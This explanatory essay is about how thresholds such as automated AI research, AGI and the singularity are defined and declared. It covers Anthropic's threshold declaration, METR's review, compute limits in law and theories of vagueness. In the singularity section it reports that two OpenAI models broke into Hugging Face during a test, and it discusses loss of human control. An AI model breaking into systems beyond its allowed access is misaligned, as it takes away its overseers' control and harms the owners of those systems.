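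In September 2026 Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work goes. Suppose Claude's share used to take about 26 percent of the total time. Even if Claude did that share instantly, research would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the increase in speed would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 percent. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

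It also means Anthropic could cross the threshold for speed long before its models could replace its researchers. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, for overlooking this possibility. That report relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

### "Observe or expect"

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company held this rating with noticeably less conviction because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR saw, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two.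 The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This shows how a sharp cut-off can distort the reporting of an uncertain number. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any of the measurement errors, yet it allowed Anthropic to describe its position as below the threshold.

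In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, read the group's later assessment and thought Anthropic had now crossed the threshold.

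METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it in the past. It also said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
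- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models.

The day before the declaration, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not believe the model had met the threshold, but it was uncertain. The card does not contradict the prospectus, because the card assesses one model and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research.

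Anthropic could make the declaration because the threshold is worded "observe or expect". Without "expect", it would have had to show a doubling in past results, which METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 neither establishes nor rules out. Observation is also slow, because it takes several new models to distinguish a lasting change in the trend from a single good release. If the rate of progress has doubled, a year of waiting for those models allows two years' worth of progress at the old rate. A company that wants to take precautions before the acceleration therefore has to rely on forecasts.

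Forecasts are harder to check than measurements, especially when the forecasts are secret. METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts of how future models would perform. As Zinner observes, the prospectus does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The policy sets no time limit either. On a literal reading, a company confident of a doubling in 2035 could declare the threshold met today, while one that preferred to wait could call its expectations too uncertain. The flexible wording led to an earlier declaration in this case, but a less cautious company could use it to delay one.

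The declaration did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company's planned measures include ambitious security research, centralised logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports that outside experts review. It had already launched the security projects by April. The policy also lists stronger measures for the whole industry, such as protecting models against the most capable states, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. After the declaration, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

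A company that decides for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has less reason to deny crossing it if the consequences are small. If crossing required a pause, every tenth of a point in METR's estimate would be worth a great deal of money, and outside reviewers with access to internal data would matter much more. Anthropic has moved partway toward outside review by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

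### Computing power in law

Legislators have mostly based their thresholds on the amount of computation used in training, which companies can calculate in advance. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, from 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used 10^26, together with a training cost of more than $100 million.

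A developer can estimate the figure for an ordinary language model from a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, nearly four times the European threshold and well under the Californian one. Neither threshold marks a point at which AI becomes dangerous, so nothing about the model explains the different treatment.

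Computing power is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Computing power tracked ability fairly well while developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text, but the link weakens as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. If developers also triple the computing power they use each year, a training run that only a few companies can afford becomes routine in about two years, and the law covers a growing number of unremarkable models. The American export controls of the 1990s had the same problem with ordinary computers.

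Training computation also leaves out much of what has made recent AI more capable. Reasoning models perform many additional operations each time they answer a question, and a developer can use little computation to train a small model on the output of a large one. If METR is right that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, a regulator who tracked only that quantity would have missed the acceleration.

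Legislators keep using computing-power thresholds mainly because the alternatives work less well. Ability can't be tested until a model exists, and developers can train for the test. Two honest engineers will also roughly agree on how much computation a model took, but they can't be expected to agree on whether it is "generally smarter than humans". A high threshold spares universities and small firms from the paperwork. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI policy, argued in 2024 that computing power works best as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine what precautions a developer must take.

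The European law comes close to this. Its threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt. The European Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, and can update the threshold without a new act of parliament. California requires officials to recommend each year whether to change its definitions. These arrangements make the proxy's errors easier to correct, though they don't make it more accurate. They work only if officials keep up with AI progress, and an acceleration of the kind METR described would give them less time between revisions.

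### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known legal use of "AGI" was in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. The contract relied on OpenAI's charter, which defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft therefore risked losing access to the most valuable technology at a time its partner chose, and the definition included no test for whether a system qualified.

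The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Critics mocked this financial test as a definition of intelligence, with some reason. A company could earn that much from advertising around a mediocre chatbot, or build a brilliant machine and earn little because competitors had built one too.

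The reported profit test made more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft needed to know that it would get its return before losing its rights, and the test measured something close to that. It was still less exact than the dollar figure suggests. The systems had to be "capable of" generating the profits, and they might reach that point years before any money arrived, so the two sides could have ended up arguing over forecasts of those profits.

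In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, so the panel's verdict would have fewer consequences. The verdict could still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. In April 2026, the companies agreed that these payments would continue until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI's technology made, so OpenAI's declaration of "the AGI era" in September did not affect the payments.

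The two companies had excellent lawyers and a strong interest in a workable definition. They tried a board's judgment, a sum of money and a panel before settling on calendar dates, which anyone can check. Dates suited them because the dispute was about dividing revenue. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous machine from being built can't rely on dates, because it doesn't know when that would happen.

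### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably", and strong public support for doing so. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign.

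Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. "Significantly" and "essentially all" both leave borderline cases, but timing is a more serious problem. Nobody can show that a machine outperforms everyone until someone has built it, and by then the prohibition has failed. An inspector who visits a laboratory halfway through a training run needs another way to decide whether to stop it.

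Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied by comparing AI with medicines. Legislators required companies to show that new drugs were safe without first listing every way a drug might cause harm. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to convince independent experts that it could keep its system under control, and it would not get permission if it couldn't predict the system's capabilities. This answers part of the objection by moving the burden of proof from the inspector to the developer. But drug regulators know which products to examine because companies have to apply before selling any new medicine. An AI regulator would still need to decide which training runs require an application, or else review all of them, including student projects.

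In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft international agreement that uses training compute as a proxy for superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. The limit for the ban is a tenth of the European threshold, and Llama 3.1 exceeded it almost fortyfold but was nowhere near superintelligence. The researchers set it low deliberately, to allow for better algorithms and their own uncertainty about where the danger begins. The draft shows that a government could enforce a ban without first defining superintelligence exactly, but the ban would prohibit many systems that everyone agrees are not superintelligent, including some that millions of people already use.

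## Had the singularity begun in 2026?

In 2026, several of the most powerful people in AI said that a historic threshold had arrived or was close. Shivam puts their best-known statements in order:

- On 23 March, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that he believed AI had effectively reached AGI already.
- On 20 May, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He called recent progress in AI agents a dress rehearsal.
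- On 22 July, Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity".
- On 25 July, the podcast Relentless released an interview in which Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

Huang was talking about a level of ability, and *Have we reached the AI singularity?* in The Week reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Hassabis placed humanity at the start of the approach to the singularity. Only Musk and Altman said it had begun, and Axios notes that Musk had been saying so since January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "the AI exponential".

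Altman did not define "singularity", so journalists had to guess. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* described the singularity as the moment when AI gets better results than people.

### Altman's earlier essay

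Altman had written about the subject more carefully in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He called AI's help with AI research only a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, though he opened the essay by declaring that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started".

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can get out. The singularity lies further in. If Altman's words are taken literally, he claimed in 2025 that people could no longer turn back and in 2026 that they had reached the singularity, and both claims could be true.

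The podcast is harder to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which predicts that the singularity will happen "bit by bit". Altman described progress as one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If so, no point on the curve is special, yet in July 2026 he said, "This is the moment." In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same observation about exponential curves, but concludes that feeling at a turning point is poor evidence of being at one, because people would feel that way anywhere on the curve. He thinks people can identify the singularity only in hindsight.

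### What the replies assumed

The replies to Altman and Musk relied on different definitions, some of which have to be inferred from what the speaker treated as evidence.

| Who | What a singularity requires | Had it begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | Science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them | Yes, its early stages |
| James Barrat, author on AI risk | AI slips out of human control | Yes |
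| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | AI does much of the research on AI | No |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, AI policy researcher | AI transforms civilisation in ways people can't control or predict | No |
| Brian Jackson, technology analyst | AI escapes control, sets its own goals and sustains itself | No |
| Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, University of Sydney | AI exceeds human intelligence and keeps improving itself | No |

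In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that AI was producing impressive breakthroughs in mathematics and taking over programming. Clark based his "yes" on the same kind of progress. The two could agree about every result and still give different answers, because Clark's definition depends only on whether people can follow what is happening.

Both sides also cited an incident shortly before Altman's interview came out, in which two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a test. Barrat saw it as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed incompetent security. None of them disputed that the models had gone where they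 should not have, but they disagreed about whether losing control of one system for a time amounts to losing control of AI.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave a definition close to Clark's but rejected Altman's claim. He told Popular Science that once machines take over science and engineering, progress becomes too fast for people to keep up. He already saw a small version of this in AI research, where he said experts no longer know the state of the art. But he said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". On his account, the singularity requires machines to do the science themselves, and people's failure to keep up is a consequence.

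Russell doubted that Altman believed his own statement. He pointed out that in June, Altman had said AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good objection if the singularity requires automated research, but Altman's essay describes a gradual process that could begin long before then. "Significant fraction" is also vague. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude was already leading about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026, which might count as a significant fraction.

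Two South African experts, Sidley and Rosman, came closer to disagreeing about facts. They both took recursive self-improvement as the test but differed on whether AI had met it (van Rooyen, 2026, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*). Their disagreement may still be partly about meaning, since people who accept this test can differ on how much human help it allows.

Marcus instead went through several definitions and argued that AI met none of them. The same exercise gives more mixed results with the evidence available in December 2026.

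### Accelerating change: met in AI and mathematics

On the stricter reading of this meaning, the rate of progress itself has to rise.

AI progress has sped up. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. New models also come out more often. According to figures that Shivam quotes, 444 days passed between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, but only about 60 days between Anthropic's frontier models in 2026. This is weaker evidence than METR's, because a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller.

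Mathematics has sped up too. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists the results of a single autumn:

- In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
- In October, it lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work grows with the size of the matrices, from about 2.37 to 9/4.
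- Soon afterwards, a team of Google's AI agents posted six papers in one day, with no human involvement after the first prompt.
- In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation within five hours of each other.
- In the same week, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers that dates from 1859.

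In August, Claude had only a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Bauschard considers the three months between that result and the full proof the most important part of the story. One short gap is weak evidence about the rate of progress, since a single idea can be enough to solve a problem, but the whole list is hard to dismiss as luck.

### Recursive self-improvement: not met

Bauschard argues that AI is producing knowledge that people use to build better AI, and that this loop is what "singularity" always meant. AI does help to build better AI, but this definition is so broad that it fits 1960 as well as 2026. As Crowcroft points out, people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have used software to improve software since the first compilers.

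One of Bauschard's examples, a new record for the matrix multiplication exponent, is also weaker than it looks. AI models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, but a lower exponent need not make them faster or cheaper to train. The exponent describes how the amount of work grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, and earlier record-breaking methods saved work only on matrices far too large for any real computer.

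The stricter definition requires AI to build its successors with little or no human direction. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. In an experiment Shivam describes, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the starting performance and the best available, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic said its models still lagged well behind in choosing their own goals. According to the law firm Katten's *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), one developer expects to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

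In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Riemer and Peter give another reason for answering no. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed once training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. Bostrom similarly compares current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

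This shows that a model can't become more intelligent as it works, but Good's argument requires only a machine that can design a better machine, which a model with fixed weights could do. Similarly, species evolve even though animals can't rewrite their own genes. Fixed weights do slow the loop, because each round has to wait for someone to train a new model.

### Intelligence explosion: undecidable

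METR's doubling could be the start of an intelligence explosion, or it could be the one-off jump that the Forethought researchers expected from automation, with no further acceleration.

To tell these apart, one would have to watch several more generations of models, because the disagreement is about facts and no choice of definition will settle it. If progress went from twice the old rate to three and then five times, without a matching rise in staff or chips, that would be strong evidence of an explosion. If it stayed at twice the old rate, that would be evidence against one.

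### Superhuman minds: not met

Musk defended his claim by saying that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That is true, but Good's ultraintelligent machine must far surpass people at all intellectual activities. In Epoch AI's November tests, no model met the group's standard for employees on any task.

Marcus used a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and writing legal briefs without invented cases. In July he counted no more than two that AI could do. Another task is making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Anyone updating his count would have to decide whether the Riemann proof qualifies, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and a mathematician worked on the proof with Claude. The verdict would be the same either way, since AI still couldn't do most of the tasks.

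Riemer and Peter argue that people and machines are not climbing "a single ladder", so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If they are right, the question has no answer, and they cannot also claim that AI has failed to surpass human intelligence. Good's definition avoids this difficulty because it compares people and machines one activity at a time. A machine that beat every person at every activity would be ahead on any reasonable scale.

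### Prediction horizon: not met

Altman's record is evidence against the idea that nobody can predict the future any more. In the same essay where he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon, he predicted that 2026 would probably bring AI systems capable of "novel insights". The proofs of that autumn showed he was right. Other forecasters have underestimated AI, in some cases badly, but a forecast that is a few years too slow is still much better than a guess. Most things outside AI, such as next year's population, are as predictable as ever.

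Clark's definition is about understanding what has already happened, and it cannot settle whether the singularity had begun in 2026. He was writing about an AI system that completed a proof in quantum computing on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it, so people can now know that a theorem is true before any of them understands why.

Mathematicians sometimes catch up quickly. Within weeks of OpenAI's October paper on matrix multiplication, independent mathematicians had written up the argument and extended it. Whether people in general are keeping up depends on whose understanding counts. No single scientist has been able to follow all of science for a very long time, so by that standard the singularity began long ago. Nobody has measured whether everyone's combined understanding is keeping up.

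### Loss of human control: not met

Marcus wrote that people "can still perfectly well shut this stuff off", which seems true of any particular system in public use. He added that greed is the main reason they don't, which makes his point less reassuring. A company that can switch off its own models still can't stop the rest of the industry.

More than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking governments to prepare ways to slow AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Governments could still act together, so control is not lost in this sense either, but keeping it depends on cooperation that nobody has yet tried at this scale.

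### A break in human affairs: not met

According to Ulam, von Neumann expected an end to human affairs as people knew them. Daily life in December 2026 does not fit that description. World economic growth in 2025 was not unusual, and neither were the Stanford group's output and productivity indicators in July 2026. Kurzweil's version, in which people merge with machines, is even further away.

The employment evidence is mixed. ABC News reported thousands of job cuts that companies attributed to AI, while Marcus pointed to large employers that were hiring again after finding AI costly or limited. Both groups of companies may have had other reasons for their decisions. A broader Anthropic study published in March found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the workers most exposed to AI.

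These figures show that the break had not happened, but they are a poor guide to whether it was coming. Most of them predate the autumn's advances, and even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take much longer to affect everyone else.

### Point of no return: undecidable

Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon can never return, but to them "everything still seems the same as before". If the singularity is like this, neither normal daily life nor an extraordinary week in mathematics is evidence of whether it has begun.

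The comparison is limited because nobody has a formula for locating the horizon in AI. A physicist who knows a black hole's mass can calculate where its horizon is, so a traveller could know the moment of crossing without feeling anything. For AI, one would have to know whether governments and companies could still change course if they tried, which depends partly on decisions they haven't made yet.

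Robert Szczerba, a technology executive quoted in The Week, saw no evidence of a runaway cycle and argued that fast progress doesn't mean "we've passed a point of no return". He is right about fast progress, but the lack of a runaway cycle doesn't show that people can still turn back. Kokotajlo argued in his essay on AI takeover that they could lose that chance while the dangerous system is still in the laboratory.

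## Does a threshold have to be sharp to be useful?

If you remove one grain from a heap of sand, it is still a heap, because one grain is too little to make the difference. If that holds at every step, there is still a heap when three grains are left, or even none. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap" and usually credited to Eubulides, a fourth-century BC philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the argument needs a series of cases ordered by whatever determines whether a word such as "heap" applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other.

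The same argument works with AI. Imagine 1,001 systems, numbered 0 to 1,000. System 0 filters spam, while system 1,000 could redesign itself in a day and remake the world economy in a year. Each system is slightly better than the last because its developer trained it for an hour longer. It seems that one more hour of training can't turn ordinary AI into Singularity-class AI. But then, since system 0 isn't Singularity-class, neither is system 1, nor system 2, and so on up to system 1,000.

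Unlike one more grain of sand, one more hour of training might cross a real threshold. Adding a little uranium to a lump just below critical mass can start a chain reaction that was impossible before. If an intelligence explosion works like this, the threshold exists however people define "singularity". It might still be useless as a test, because growth just above the threshold could look the same as growth just below it for a century. The other senses of "singularity", such as a break in human affairs, don't suggest a sharp threshold.

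### Three theories of the borderline

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks there is an exact point at which a heap stops being a heap. Williamson (2016) argues that vagueness is a problem about knowledge and that ordinary logic doesn't need to be revised, a view called epistemicism. It implies that one of the 1,001 systems is the first Singularity-class AI, but nobody can find out which. He thinks the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but no one knows all those uses or how they combine to fix it.

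Even epistemicists admit that this is hard to believe, especially for a label that few people have used, and none carefully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson replies that a claim is false by default when usage doesn't favour calling it either true or false. On that view, a borderline system would not be Singularity-class.

His account of why people can't find the line has a more practical consequence. When knowledge is inexact, a person can know that a case is on one side of a line only if slightly different cases are on that side too. Otherwise, a correct judgment would be luck. So a developer can know that a system is below a dangerous level only if slightly more capable systems would also be below it. Even people who don't believe that words have hidden boundaries therefore have a reason to stop some distance short of that level.

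Supervaluationism avoids hidden boundaries. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats a vague sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that "economic growth has become explosive" can reasonably mean growth above any figure from 20 to 30 percent a year. The sentence is then false at 3 percent, true at 35 percent and neither at 25 percent. "This AI is Singularity-class" would likewise be true only if it were true on every reasonable way of making it precise. Speakers would first have to choose a sense of "singularity", because the theory is meant for words with a single vague meaning.

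Kit Fine's theory also explains how people can reason about borderline cases. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, neither "it is pink" nor "it is red" is true. But "it is both pink and red" is false, because no sharpening puts it in both categories. Similarly, if one borderline AI is better than another at everything and cheaper to run, no sharpening makes only the worse one Singularity-class. People can therefore rank some systems before they agree on a threshold.

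However, the theory has the odd result that "One of the 1,001 systems is the first Singularity-class AI" is true, because every sharpening has a first one, even though it isn't true of any particular system that it is the first. "Reasonable" is also vague, since some people might accept 15 percent growth as a cut-off for "explosive" and others might not.

In the third theory, truth comes in degrees, from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Smith (2008) defends a version in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*. Suppose "this system is Singularity-class" becomes truer by 0.001 at each step of the series. Under the usual rules, each premise of the form "if this system isn't Singularity-class, neither is the next" is 0.999 true. The argument seems convincing because each premise is almost completely true, but it fails because the small shortfalls add up over a thousand steps.

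Williamson uses a pair of identical heaps to argue against degrees of truth, and the argument works equally well with two copies of one AI model. Suppose that, for each copy, the claim that it is Singularity-class is half true. In standard fuzzy logic, "not" subtracts the degree of truth from 1, and "and" takes the lower of two degrees. "The first copy is Singularity-class and the second isn't" is therefore half true, when it should be plainly false.

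Anyone who uses degrees of truth also needs a way to assign the numbers. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on one definition of AGI, but that doesn't make "GPT-5 is AGI" 57 percent true, because the total depends on weights that the test's designers chose. A degree of truth is also different from a probability. A forecaster who gives AGI a 70 percent chance is unsure what will happen, while someone who says "this system is AGI" is 0.7 true may know every fact about the system.

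None of these theories provides a way to find the line by running more tests, so anyone who needs a yes or no has to choose where to draw it. The mathematician Émile Borel thought the question of whether something is a heap was "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer" (quoted in *Vagueness*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

### Carnap's method

A speaker can't give a vague word a sharp boundary just by intending one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker who intends "child" to mean "person under eighteen" doesn't change the word's literal meaning. Listeners would take the speaker to be adapting the word for a special purpose.

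The philosopher Rudolf Carnap turned such adaptation into a method, which he called explication: replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for a given purpose. One first uses examples to clarify which uses of the old word matter, and then defines the replacement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists the four requirements that Carnap set in 1950:

- Similarity: the new concept preserves the uses of the old one that matter.
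- Exactness: clear rules determine when it applies.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people to state general laws or prove theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Similarity doesn't require the two concepts to cover exactly the same things. When astronomers defined "planet" in 2006, they excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. An explication can't be correct or incorrect, only more or less useful, and one word may need several explications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes how Carnap separated two meanings of "the evidence confirms the theory". It can mean that the theory is probably true given the evidence, or that the evidence makes the theory more probable than before. Mixing up these meanings had led to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other.

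"Transformative AI" is arguably an explication of "Singularity-class AI". Both terms classify an AI by its effect on history, but "transformative AI" compares that effect to the industrial revolution, which is clearer than a comparison with a black hole. The new term has also been fruitful, because once Davidson defined explosive growth as 30 percent a year, economists could ask which economic models produce it.

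On the other hand, the term drops superhuman minds and the end of predictability, which many people consider the whole point of the singularity. A system that does nothing but science could qualify. The original comparison with past revolutions isn't very exact. The growth figure that makes it exact measures an economy, so it can't be used to grade an AI that nobody has deployed. Brun (2016) reserves "explication" for changes that serve a theory, as opposed to exactness added for practical reasons. Karnofsky's purpose was to choose grants, so Davidson's version qualifies as an explication more easily than Karnofsky's.

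The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication on the grounds that replacing the concept in a question changes the subject instead of answering the question. Carnap replied that many such questions arise only because ordinary language is imprecise. Both points apply to the singularity. "Has the singularity begun?" may have no answer until someone replaces "singularity" with a more precise concept, but a person worried about losing control to a superhuman mind learns little from a growth rate. "Transformative AI" is best seen as an explication of one part of the idea, the break in history. Superhuman ability and runaway improvement need their own explications, much as "confirms" needed two.

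### Adults, recessions and moving lines

People manage well with many vague words because an institution has set a cutoff. People mature gradually, but many countries treat them as adults from their eighteenth birthday. The cutoff is arbitrary, and legislators can set different ages for driving or buying alcohol without deciding what adulthood is.

The term "recession" is useful even without a fixed numerical threshold. A common rule of thumb is two successive quarters of falling output, but in the United States a committee of economists weighs several indicators. Early figures for 2022 showed two quarters of decline, but the committee did not declare a recession. Its decisions can also be slow, which matters less to historians than to someone who has just lost a job. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had begun a year earlier.

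These examples show that a threshold doesn't have to be sharp to be useful, but both words have advantages that "Singularity-class" lacks. Recessions recur, so economists can check a rule against past cases, and legislators can change a badly placed age limit before it does too much harm. Most people also accept the authority of legislators and the committee. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes auditing any AI definition by asking who wrote it, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. It argues that a safety standard written by the company it regulates is suspect even if the technical content is good.

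Without a settled line or judge, a forecast can't be scored. Forecasters often use the Brier score, in which lower is better:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives Singularity-class AI a 70 percent chance scores 0.09 if it arrives and 0.49 if it doesn't. If that forecaster can decide afterwards what counts, they can always score 0.09. A rival who gave it 30 percent can also score 0.09 by deciding that it hasn't arrived, so both can claim to have been right.

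A vague threshold also makes a promise hard to enforce. Williamson imagines a council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place, where a large fine might depend on what "heap" means. A company that promised to stop before building Singularity-class AI could similarly argue that its newest model was only nearly in that class. And someone who claims that the singularity has begun could avoid refutation by answering each counterexample with a new definition.

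The damage in these cases comes from letting an interested party change the threshold afterwards. An exact number is not good enough if its author can revise it at will, but a vague criterion often is if a named, independent judge applies it, as with recessions.

Settling a definition won't make forecasters agree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data still reach very different conclusions. But a fixed definition does make it possible to check later whose forecast was closer.

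### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to set a single threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports an example from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, who counts AI as transformative once it passes an "Economic Turing Test" for half of all jobs, weighted by money. A single threshold suits a bet or a contract, but the result then depends entirely on one measurement. The threshold also changes people's incentives even if the technology stays the same, as the difference between 1.97 and 2 did for Anthropic.

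Forecasters can instead use a ladder of milestones, each harder than the last and each with a predicted date. Sarma and colleagues complain that too few forecasts have resolved to show whose methods work, and a ladder produces resolved forecasts within a year or two. However, AI may not reach the milestones in order. A system could reach the research milestone before a supposedly easier one about ordinary office work.

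A third approach is to set warning levels below the point of danger. The distance should depend on how long precautions take and how wrong the test might be:

warning level = danger level / (m × 2^(p/d))

Here m is the factor by which the test might underestimate the AI, p is the time that precautions take, and d is the time the AI's ability takes to double. Suppose danger begins with AI that can do tasks that take a person 1,000 hours. If the test could underestimate the AI by a factor of two, precautions take eight months, and ability doubles every four months, the warning level is 1,000/(2 × 4), or 125 hours. If ability doubles every two months instead, the warning level falls to about 31 hours.

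| What a threshold has to state | One stipulated line | Ladder of dated milestones | Early-warning levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | One | A different one for each milestone | An ability that develops before the danger |
| Cut-off | One number | One per milestone, with a predicted date | The estimated danger level, minus a safety margin |
| Whose abilities or output | One model, company or economy | Can differ between milestones | Usually one model or company |
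| Test | One measurement, which has to be right | Several, so one bad test does less harm | One that developers can repeat often |
| When people can recognise the crossing | Depends on the quantity | Early milestones well before the last | Before the danger, if the margin is large enough |

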